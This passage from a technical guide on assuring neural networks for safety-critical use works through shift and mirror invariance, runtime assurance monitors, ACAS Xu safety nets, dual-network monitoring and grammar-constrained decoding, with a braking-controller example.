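Replacing y with −y only swaps the two terms of the average, so the result cannot change. Suppose training had added 0.4y to the first unit, giving h1 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v + 0.4y + 2). At d = 10 and v = 10, h1 is 3.4 for y = 1 and 2.6 for y = −1, and h2 is 2 in both cases. The outputs are 4.4 and 3.6, which violates R3. Averaging these two outputs gives 4.0 for both values of y.

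The averaged controller meets R3, but it uses y badly. At this gap and speed, the two contributions of 0.4y cancel for any offset up to 7.5 metres, so the braking stays at 4.0. Beyond 7.5 metres, one copy of h1 is zero while the other keeps growing, so the braking increases. At y = 10 the controller brakes at 4.5, harder than for an object straight ahead.

Making an output equivariant also requires reversing the transformation on each output before averaging. If a network returned steering angles of −5 degrees for y = 1 and 3 degrees for y = −1, the averaged angles would be −4 and 4.

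Averaging takes more computation as the number of transformations grows. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) reports that evaluating every shift of a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 times as much computation as a single run. There are infinitely many continuous rotations, so a program cannot run them all. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves that averaging over a smaller set chosen for each input is enough, as long as the set transforms along with the input. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that if the set includes every transformation, the result is the ordinary average. Averaging can also affect other requirements, so a team has to recheck those when it combines guarantees.

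### Turning each input into a standard pose

A standard-pose method, or canonicalization, first transforms the input into a standard form and then runs the network once. For example, the controller's code could mirror the scene whenever the object is on the right. An object at y = −2 with w = 1 becomes (2, −1), while one at y = 2 with w = 1 stays as it is. The network can still distinguish an approaching object from a departing one, which it could not do if it received only the absolute values of y and w. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that frame-averaging methods can also be understood as canonicalization.

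The drawback is that the standard pose can jump. For example, when an object crosses the car's path from right to left at 1 m/s, the network receives (0.01, −1) at y = −0.01 and, a moment later, (0.01, 1) at y = 0.01. The braking may change abruptly even though the real situation has hardly changed.

Any rule for choosing which pairs to mirror must have a jump somewhere. Suppose y and w change smoothly from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) without both being zero at once. A rule without jumps must mirror either every pair along the way or none of them, so it gives the two ends different standard forms. But the ends are mirror images of each other, so they should have the same form. More generally, *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that under rotations and reflections, n points in d dimensions have no continuous standard pose if n is greater than d. The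 pair (y, w) is the case n = 2 and d = 1. With y alone, n is 1, and the standard form |y| has no jump. Averaging a continuous network over a fixed, finite set of continuous transformations never creates a jump, so it may be worth running the network a second time where smooth braking matters.

### Sharing weights between units

Engineers can also build the symmetry into each layer by making several units use the same weights. For R3, two units are enough:

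k1 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v + 0.4y + 2)

k2 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v − 0.4y + 2)

Mirroring the object swaps k1 and k2, so the pair is equivariant. Combining the two values in a way that ignores their order then makes the result invariant. Using their average in place of h1 gives the averaged controller again. Using the smaller value gives 3.6 at y = ±1 and 4.0 at y = 0, as the version with |y| does.

Convolution applies this idea to shifts by using the same weights at every position. For example, a filter that adds each number to its right-hand neighbour turns 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 into 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. If the 3 moves one place to the right, the output does too, becoming 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. A stack of such layers is still equivariant. Adding up the final values (6 in both cases) makes the result invariant, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

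Group-equivariant networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, extend weight sharing to transformations other than translation. A layer for quarter turns applies each filter in four orientations and keeps all four output maps. Turning the image by 90 degrees turns each map and changes their order, and the later layers share weights so that their outputs change in the same way.

Weight sharing also works for lists. If a radar reports several objects, the controller can run the same network on each and use the largest result. If the network outputs braking values of 2, 4 and 1, the controller uses 4, regardless of the order in which the radar lists the objects.

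### How small shifts defeated convolutional networks

Convolution applies the same weights at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, but most networks also contain layers for which this does not hold. For decades, engineers assumed that convolution made image classifiers insensitive to small shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early network of this type in the 1980s, wrote that its response was "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all."

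Those layers perform downsampling, which reduces the amount of computation by keeping only some of the values, often every second one. Zhang gives an example with max pooling, which here splits a row of numbers into pairs and keeps the larger number in each:

| Input row | After max pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 (shifted by one) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

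A shift of one place doubles the average that the classifier receives. A shift of two places would leave it unchanged, because the pairs would move with the numbers. Each further downsampling layer makes these harmless shifts rarer. The network InceptionResNetV2 shrinks the image by a factor of about 60 in each direction, so only about one shift in 3,600 is harmless.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect on six trained networks. They moved each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, without searching for harmful shifts, and recorded how often the top answer changed. When they moved the edges of a crop, the top answers of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel,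 these networks' top answers changed for 11% to 29%.

The networks were trained on randomly positioned crops, a form of data augmentation that should have taught them to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that it did so only for typical pictures. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are mostly close-ups with the face in the middle. The chance of a change was near zero for images that closely resembled the training photographs, but close to 30% for unusual ones. The architecture did not extend the invariance learned from typical images to other images.

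### Blurring before downsampling

Signal-processing engineers had long known to blur a signal before discarding part of it, a step called anti-aliasing. Zhang split max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second value, and put a fixed blur between them. In the example above, the two rows become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They are much more alike, and both now average 0.75.

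On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network gave the same answer for two random shifts of one image. With the strongest of three blurs, ResNet50's consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0% even though blurring removes information. On the small images of CIFAR-10, an even stronger blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and added 12% to the running time. Zhang also let training adjust a blur that had reached 98.4% consistency with augmentation, and consistency fell to 97.3%. The loss function did not measure consistency, so it did not penalize the drop.

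Blurring does not guarantee shift invariance, because a later activation function can undo its effect. If the next unit subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the first row in the example becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so their averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss used a similar example to explain why a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of Zhang's networks about 15% of the time in the test with black backgrounds.

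They also trained a network without downsampling on CIFAR-10. Its predictions never changed when the image moved over the black background, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to an ordinary version's. Omitting downsampling takes too much memory and computation for large images.

### Choosing the grid by its contents

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, kept downsampling but changed how the layer chooses which values to keep. A row can be split into two halves, the values at even positions and those at odd positions. An ordinary layer always keeps the same positions, so shifting the row by one makes it keep the values it would otherwise discard. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever half has the larger sum of squares. After a shift, the two halves swap positions but contain the same values, so the layer keeps the same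 numbers. For an image, the layer chooses among four such parts. In effect, each downsampling layer puts its input into a standard pose.

A ResNet-18 with these layers gave the same answer for every shifted ImageNet photograph in the test, while the ordinary version did so for 80.4% of them. Accuracy also rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On CIFAR-10, consistency under shifts was 100% even before training, when the weights were random.

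Built-in invariance had the clearest advantage over learned invariance on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network that used blurring. The network with polyphase sampling remained 100% consistent, although it classified fewer than half of the upside-down images correctly.

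The method can fail if two parts have exactly the same sum of squares. In versions that combined it with blurring, this happened for 2 and 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet images. To meet a requirement that covers every input, the method needs a rule for ties.

The guarantee also depends on how the network handles image borders. Convolution needs values beyond the edge, and many networks use zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić used circular padding, which treats the left edge as the neighbour of the right edge, and tested circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other. With zero padding and shifted crops, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% with the repair and 90.8% without it.

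### Shifts by part of a pixel

A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, found that a network with polyphase sampling gave the same answer after a half-pixel shift for only 93.2% of images, against 92.0% for the unmodified network. They designed a network that is invariant to fractional shifts too, by removing every operation that creates detail too fine for the pixel grid. The activation function was the hardest part, because ReLU introduces sharp corners, which contain unlimited fine detail. They replaced the original activation function with a quadratic polynomial, which adds only a limited amount of fine detail. The network applies the polynomial on a finer grid, then filters out the detail that is too fine for the original grid.

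The result was 100% consistent for both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, training took 418 hours instead of 84, and processing an image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. The proof covers circular shifts and assumes ideal interpolation between pixels.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, have further weak points, such as the codes that mark each patch's position. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned these parts, but polynomial activations made the network much less accurate, so they kept the original activation function and added filtering. The measured consistency was about 99.5%, which is good, but the architecture does not guarantee consistency.

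### Real camera movements

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new content enters on the other. No network can be invariant to every such movement, because the object itself may leave the frame. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested one-pixel movements of this kind on models including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, whose developers had trained them on very large image collections in the hope that scale would bring robustness.

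For about 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed the model's internal description enough that a search for the most similar picture returned a different one. The predicted label changed less often, for 7% of images with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP. With the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues, which is exactly invariant to circular shifts, the search result still changed for about 10% of images and the label for 3%. Later vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have similar problems. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) shows a two-pixel shift changing an answer from "yes" to "no".

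Shifman and Weiss proposed another standard-pose method. Before classification, fixed code scores every possible crop of the image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Even a random scoring formula that doesn't look for the object works, because it selects the same crop after a shift unless that crop has left the picture or a higher-scoring one has entered. With DINOv2 and no retraining, the method reduced the share of changed search results to about 5%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%. The method can be made exactly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts.

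| Repair | Exact for which shifts | Condition at the borders | Accuracy before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring (Zhang) | None | – | 76.2%, 77.0% | Up to 12% more running time, measured on small images |
| No downsampling (Azulay and Weiss) | Whole-pixel | Object stays in view on a plain background | About 80% for both (CIFAR-10) | Impractical for large images |
| Polyphase sampling (Chaman and Dokmanić) | Whole-pixel circular, except ties | Circular padding | 82.1%, 82.1% | Training 93 hours instead of 84 |
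| Alias-free convolutional network (Michaeli and colleagues) | Whole-pixel and fractional circular | Circular padding | 82.1%, 81.0% | Training 418 hours instead of 84 |
| Alias-free transformer (Michaeli and Soudry) | None, but about 99.5% consistent | Circular padding | 82.0%, 81.8% | Training 487 hours instead of 69 |
| Crop selection (Shifman and Weiss) | Whole-pixel circular, in an adapted version | Circular shifts | 84.1%, about 82.5% for camera shifts | Scoring every crop |

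The accuracy figures come from different base networks, so they show the effect of each repair but can't be used to rank the networks. The figures for polyphase sampling come from the comparison by Michaeli and colleagues.

### Tracing invariance through every layer

Suppose a team in 2015 had traced the requirement "a one-pixel shift shall not change the class" to a network's convolutional layers. A reviewer could have read the code, followed the argument about shared weights and approved the link. The argument would have been correct for those layers, but the network would still have violated the requirement because of the pooling layers between them, which the trace omitted.

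A trace for invariance therefore has to include every operation between the raw input and the output, with the reason each one respects the transformation. For an image network, these operations include any resizing before the first layer, the padding, the activation functions, the normalization steps and the way the last layer combines positions. Overlooking one operation can leave the invariance incomplete. When Michaeli and colleagues made five successive changes to their network, consistency for whole-pixel shifts was 97.0% after the fourth and reached 100% only after the fifth.

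The requirement must also specify which shifts it covers. "Invariant to shifts" could refer to whole-pixel circular shifts, which polyphase sampling handles, or to camera movements, for which none of these repairs gives an exact guarantee. Some real movements do produce circular shifts, such as turning a 360-degree camera or moving an object across a uniform background.

Reviewers can also test a structural guarantee by giving the network random weights and comparing its outputs for original and transformed inputs. A structural guarantee holds for any weights, so a difference larger than rounding error disproves it. Passing the test does not prove the guarantee, but the test would have immediately exposed the problem with ordinary downsampling. It takes little compute and no training data.

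### Rotations on a pixel grid

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position. For a 10-degree turn, software has to estimate the new values from neighbouring pixels, and the corners of the image leave the frame. Two 45-degree turns give a blurrier image than one 90-degree turn. An exact guarantee for pixel images therefore usually covers only quarter turns and reflections, and the team has to measure the error for other angles.

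Coordinate inputs avoid this problem. A program can rotate a list of radar points by any angle with no loss except rounding, and the distances between the points stay the same.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Mirroring a road sign that points left produces one that points right. A classifier that is invariant to mirroring gives both signs the same label, so it must get at least one wrong. Objects lower in a picture from a car's front camera are usually closer, and a fully shift-invariant network discards that clue. Azulay and Weiss warned that guaranteed invariance might reduce accuracy on photographs in which people tend to place the subject in the middle.

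R3 has the same weakness where the two sides of the road differ. Suppose the best braking is 5 for an object on the oncoming-lane side and 3 for one on the pavement side. A controller that meets R3 must be wrong by at least 1 in one of these cases.

Engineers can sometimes restore an exact symmetry by describing more of the scene. If the controller also receives L and R, the types of surface to the left and right of the car, the requirement becomes

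a(d, v, y, L, R) = a(d, v, −y, R, L)

Mirroring now swaps the surfaces along with the object. The new requirement is true even when the two sides of the road differ, provided L and R record every difference. All four constructions still apply. With averaging, for example, the network would run once on the original scene and once with y reversed and L and R swapped.

### Built-in symmetry at large scale

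Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry is still worthwhile when data and computing power are plentiful. The alternative is augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on many transformed copies of each example. Much of the evidence comes from interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces.

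Several results favour networks without built-in symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found that such networks run very efficiently, although they often need more passes through the training data, and that their potential problems are easy to correct. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites studies in which the symmetry errors were negligible compared with the models' ordinary errors. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) notes that AlphaFold 3, a well-known model of biomolecular structure, also has no explicit equivariance constraints.

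Other studies found that built-in symmetry keeps its advantage. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. Augmentation made up for the ordinary networks' need for more examples, given enough passes through the data, but equivariant networks did better at every computing budget tested. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) concludes that equivariance matters more as models grow. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) suggests that augmentation may eventually close the gap completely, but only after an extremely large number of passes.

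The two sides partly measure different things. A network that takes more compute to train may still be the better choice if it runs faster once trained, because a simulation may call it millions of times.

For a safety requirement, exactness matters more than average accuracy, and the evidence on exactness is less divided. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over every transformation closed the gap in task performance but never made the network exactly equivariant. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many published models for rotational equivariance. Architectures with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while three families that had to learn it scored near zero. Models with low scores may still make only small errors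 in practice, because the test measures departures from exact symmetry.

The same study shows why a trace should name each symmetry separately. Some of the models do not have mirror symmetry built in. On a measure that is zero for a mirror-symmetric model, the UMA models scored 0.13 to 0.18, and one other model reached 0.30. Some models learned mirror symmetry almost perfectly from data, but training set size did not predict which ones.

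The braking controller needs only one extra operation, |y|, to meet R3, so saving computation is no reason to rely on augmentation. A controller trained on mirrored examples might return 4.01 for y = 1 and 3.99 for y = −1. That difference would probably be harmless, but it would violate R3. To accept it, a team would have to add a tolerance to the requirement and show, by testing or with a solver, that the network stays within it.

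## Adding fixed rules after the network

R4 requires braking of at least 6 m/s² when the gap is below 5 metres and the closing speed is above 0. The first version of the controller violates it, because it returns only 3.25 at d = 4 and v = 1. The simplest repair leaves the network alone and adds one line of ordinary code after it:

if d < 5 and v > 0: a = max(a, 6)

This line raises 3.25 to 6. The braking in this region is now at least 6 whatever number the network returns, so R4 holds for any weights. The rule also makes the braking jump at a gap of 5 metres, which violates R5.

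### Tracing a rule

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that DO-178C applies without modification to the conventional software around a network. Engineers can therefore give the rule everything that the weights lack. Its low-level requirement could read "when d is below 5 m and v is above 0 m/s, the function shall return the larger of a and 6 m/s²." The tag goes directly above the line, and four tests cover the cases:

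| Case | d | v | Network's braking | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking too weak | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 6 |
| Braking already strong enough | 2 | 15 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Gap exactly at the limit | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap not shrinking | 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Code coverage is informative for the rule but not for the network, where a single test can score 100%. If the team forgot the first two tests, a coverage tool would report that no test had reached the assignment. Testers can also pass values of `a` to the rule without running the network, so these tests stay valid after retraining.

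### How much a rule takes over

ECSS (2024), the European space standards body, notes in its handbook on machine learning that an AI function is always part of a complete system. The conventional parts of that system can leave most of the work to the network or take over nearly all of it:

| Form of rule | Example | What the network still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or limit a value | The rule for R4 | Braking outside the 5-metre region, and any braking above 6 inside it |
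| Replace the answer | A safety net | Every answer that the stored table lacks |
| Reject the answer | The monitor in the Runway Sign Classifier | The content of every answer that passes |
| Switch to another controller | Full braking when the car can only just stop in time | The braking until the switch |

The clipping step for R1 also limits a value, but it applies to every input, while the rule for R4 applies only in one region.

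Engineers call the last form runtime assurance. A monitor watches the system's state, and a simpler controller, which engineers can verify by conventional means, takes over before the situation becomes unrecoverable. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the method for aircraft. A draft of the European space handbook, ECSS (2023), includes a diagram of a similar idea, a "safety cage", which marks warning states as well as catastrophic ones.

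The braking controller needs something like this, because R4 acts too late at high speed. Suppose the car is 60 metres behind an object, closing at 20 m/s, and the object keeps a constant speed. The first version brakes gently initially and is still closing at about 11 m/s when the gap reaches 5 metres. The rule then applies 6 m/s² of braking, and the car hits the object at about 8 m/s.

A backup controller could simply brake at 8 m/s², the maximum under R1. To cancel a closing speed of v it needs a distance of v²/16, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the distance covered before the next check, so it switches when

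d < v²/16 + 0.1v

At 20 m/s this limit is 27 metres. If the gap is 27.5 metres, the network keeps control. If it then fails to brake, the gap is 25.5 metres a tenth of a second later, the monitor switches to the backup, and the car stops closing the gap with half a metre left. The same argument works at every speed, so the car avoids the collision whatever the network does. In the 60-metre example, the backup would take over at a gap of about 16 metres.

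The argument depends on R1, because a network that could return negative braking might speed the car up between checks. It also assumes that the brakes respond at once and that the object does not slow down. Engineers would have to add a margin for each of these assumptions, and a larger margin makes the backup interrupt the network more often.

### Safety nets

A safety net is a stored table of correct answers for the inputs on which the network is not known to be right. The code checks the table first and runs the network only if the input is not in it. To build one, engineers need a trusted answer for every input, which they rarely have.

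ACAS Xu is an exception because its lookup tables already specify the correct advisory for each stored situation, and the network only has to return the same advisory. The engineers train a network on the whole table, compare its answers with every entry, and store the entries where the two differ. Memorizing the training data is not a problem, since the network is meant to reproduce the table.

For example, the lattice for the braking controller has six stored values. If a network reproduced all of them except the one at d = 15 and v = 10, where it returned 4 instead of 5, the safety net would hold that one entry. A worse network would still be safe but would need a larger safety net. With random weights, the safety net would contain almost the entire table.

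The corrections matter because a network's errors tend to fall where a correct answer is most important. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the published ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the entries that advise Clear-of-Conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of those that advise a turn. Most entries advise Clear-of-Conflict, so an average over all entries would hide the lower agreement on turns.

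### Checking whole boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the safety net for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). The networks in their two best designs agreed with the tables on 95.4% and 95.8% of entries. Since an aircraft's position rarely falls exactly on a stored entry, they also checked the space between entries. They divided it into boxes with table entries at the corners, and used solvers to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in a box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at at least one of the box's corners. If a box failed, or the solvers could not determine whether it passed, the table entries at its corners went into the safety net.

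The check held both aircraft's speeds constant and covered only the case of zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. This left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. With all five inputs varying, there would have been about 37 billion boxes. The stored entries took 162 kB for one design and 39 kB for the other, a tiny fraction of the memory the networks needed.

If a box passes and the table gives Strong Left at one corner and Strong Right at another, the network may still give either one at any point inside. The proof rules out a third advisory, such as Clear-of-Conflict, but does not determine where in the box the advice should change from left to right.

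### The German Aerospace Center study

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center systematically studied how the network's design affects the size of the safety net. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 table entries each, and VCAS has nine with 4,053,465 each.

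They varied the activation function, the number of hidden layers (2 to 7), the number of units in each layer (25 to 200) and the form of the output, and trained every design five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. The form of the output made a large difference. The original networks learned a score for every advisory, but only the highest score affects what the pilot is told. Networks that learned only which advisory has the highest score left far fewer entries to the safety net, typically at least ten times fewer among small networks.

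| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and units in the final design | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Entries that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On an ordinary processor, an answer took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, while the real system needs one answer a second. Christensen and colleagues argue that, for every network design they tried, the comparison with every entry meets several objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, including verification against requirements.

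Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that the real system's tables need, a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the real system. HCAS has about 2.15 million entries and VCAS about 36.5 million, so plain arrays with one byte per advisory would take 2.1 MiB and 35 MiB. Both arrays would be smaller than the safety nets and give the same answers. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but an array with half a byte per advisory, enough for its nine options, would take 17 MiB. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a full-scale system to be considerably larger. The study therefore shows that safety nets work as intended, but not that they save memory.

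### Inputs between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues compared the networks with the table only at its entries, which form a grid. This is weaker evidence than a proof over whole boxes. A braking network might match its table at gaps of 10 and 15 metres but return 0 at 12 metres, and a comparison at the grid points would not reveal the error.

The system rounds every input to the nearest grid point before passing it to the table or the network. A gap of 12 metres becomes 10, so the network never receives 12. For every input, the system then returns the table's answer for the nearest grid point.

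Rounding shifts the error to the inputs. In HCAS, the grid points for the intruder's direction are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 3,100 feet. The answer can also change abruptly halfway between two grid points.

Whether rounding is acceptable depends on what the original system does between table entries, and published accounts differ. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate between neighbouring scores, and that their own rounding deliberately departs from this. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest entry. A team that treats the table as its specification first has to settle how to handle values between entries, because the table alone does not define the correct answer for most real positions.

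### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues question whether ACAS Xu needs networks at all. They converted each of its tables into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input. The diagram stores identical branches only once, and there are many of them because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advisory. This shrank each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams matched the tables on every entry. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were also faster on average than the networks.

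The diagrams store only the winning advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to combine its advice when there are several intruders. The HCAS and VCAS networks that learn only the winning advisory have the same limitation. For a single intruder, exact compression removes both the network and the need to correct it, so a team that has a complete table should try it first.

With the diagrams, Boniol and colleagues could also check the tables against the ten properties that MathWorks had used as requirements for the networks. The tables satisfied properties 3 and 4, which forbid Clear-of-Conflict in two kinds of encounter, so the three networks that violate those properties probably do so because of compression errors, not because doing nothing is good advice there. But two of the five tables violated property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. A safety net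 guarantees agreement with the table, so it would reproduce those strong turns, and somebody would still have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

### Two networks and a monitor

Engineers cannot build a safety net for a vision system, because nobody can list the correct answer for every camera image, but they can add a rule that rejects doubtful answers. The Runway Sign Classifier of Dmitriev and colleagues finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. It runs two networks on each image, and a monitor compares their answers. If the networks report different signs, or place the sign in clearly different parts of the image, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Otherwise it passes on the first network's answer.

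Each network draws a rectangle around the sign. To compare the rectangles, the monitor divides the area they share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical rectangles and 0 for separate ones. The result must be at least 0.32, which is a loose requirement. For example, two squares with sides of 10, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover 150 together, so the result is 0.33 and they pass.

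Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring the overlap on test images. The average overlap was 0.66, and they set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The curve they fitted to the measurements puts about 2% of images below the threshold. The threshold therefore controls how often the monitor rejects an answer. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of undetected errors, which would have required knowing how large the overlap is when both networks are wrong.

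Dmitriev and colleagues use two networks and a monitor in place of tracing in their safety case. Aviation rates software by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect. The complete system is meant to meet level C, but each network needs to meet only level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 level C objectives and justified five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five include the objectives on derived requirements and test coverage, which they could not meet directly.

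### When both networks make the same mistake

The monitor guarantees only that two networks agreed on every answer it lets through. If both misclassify a faded sign as the same wrong sign, in roughly the same place, the monitor accepts the wrong answer.

If each network misread 2% of signs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.04% of images, and the monitor would catch the cases in which their wrong answers differed. If both failed on the same images in the same way, the monitor would miss the full 2%. Its value therefore depends on how often the networks make the same mistake, which Dmitriev and colleagues do not report.

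To make errors shared by both networks less likely, different people developed them in different programming languages, with different architectures and with training images from two flight simulators. But both sets of images had to meet the same data requirements, which list three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. If the list omits something that matters, such as glare from a low sun, both networks may lack examples of it. The networks also share a camera, so a dirty lens would affect both.

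Research on language models gives a reason to doubt that errors are independent. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), a study of programs that translate sentences into formal notation, reports an experiment in which a model had eight attempts at each sentence. For 10.2% of sentences, all eight were invalid, which is 13 times the share expected if the attempts had failed independently. Two dissimilar networks should fail together less often than repeated attempts by a single model, but some inputs can be hard for both.

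A team can estimate how often the two networks give the same wrong answer by counting the labelled test images on which they do. This requires many images, because even if there were no such cases in 500 representative images, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.6%.

Rejecting an answer can also be unsafe. The level C version of the system warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without permission. If the monitor rejects a correct reading, the warning may not come. Rejecting an answer is even riskier in a braking controller, because doing nothing means not braking. Before adding a rule that can reject answers, engineers have to specify what the rest of the system does when one is rejected.

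### Rules for the output of language models

Developers of language models use a fixed rule of a different kind, called grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program chooses from these. The rule sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the others:

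new probability = old probability / total probability of the permitted tokens

Suppose a model judging a claim must answer "entailed", "contradicted" or "not enough information". It gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.25, "entailed" 0.10, "not enough information" 0.05, and "Well", the start of a longer reply, 0.60. The rule removes "Well" and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.40, which gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. This guarantees one of the three verdicts, but *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, points out that a model restricted in this way can score 33% by guessing.

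The guarantee covers only the format, so an output can follow the rule at every step and still be wrong. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words the model ranks highest, "great" and "huge", are not permitted. The program chooses the most likely permitted word, "real", and the text continues as "real disaster" when the correct answer was "major success".

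Tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, show the same difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rule raised Qwen3-8B's share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. The rule did not change accuracy for two other models, whose calls were already well formed.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON, a standard data format. GPT-5.4 followed the prescribed structure in 99.3% of its answers, but only 79.8% of the individual values and 46.9% of the complete answers were correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right for ordinary text, 67.2% for text from scanned pages and 23.7% for meeting transcripts. A typical error, which software that checks only the format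 would accept, was to list someone as an "American country music artist" when the source said only "country music artist". The researchers work for a company whose own model was tested but did not come first.

### Whether the format rule lowers accuracy

Earlier studies found that language models reason less well under such rules. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of the loss to the prompt, because asking for an answer in JSON changes how a model works even without the rule. They prove that the rule itself cannot make a correct answer less likely if the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same and the format permits the correct answer. Every step divides the probability of a permitted token by a number no greater than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises, as it does for "contradicted" above. On a task of joining the last letters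 of several names, adding the rule to the final step raised the accuracy of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. *The Format Tax* (2026) also found that the rule makes little difference when the prompt is the same.

The permitted answers need to include the correct one. If a claim is partly true and the format has no "partly true" verdict, the rule reduces the probability of the correct answer to zero. A false requirement built into the braking controller could likewise rule out the correct output.

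The result may also not carry over to long, complicated formats. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy could fall when the providers of commercial models enforced such a format. Without the rule, a model can leave out a difficult section and still get the rest right, but the rule forces it to fill in every part. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched exactly, so their proof does not cover partial credit.

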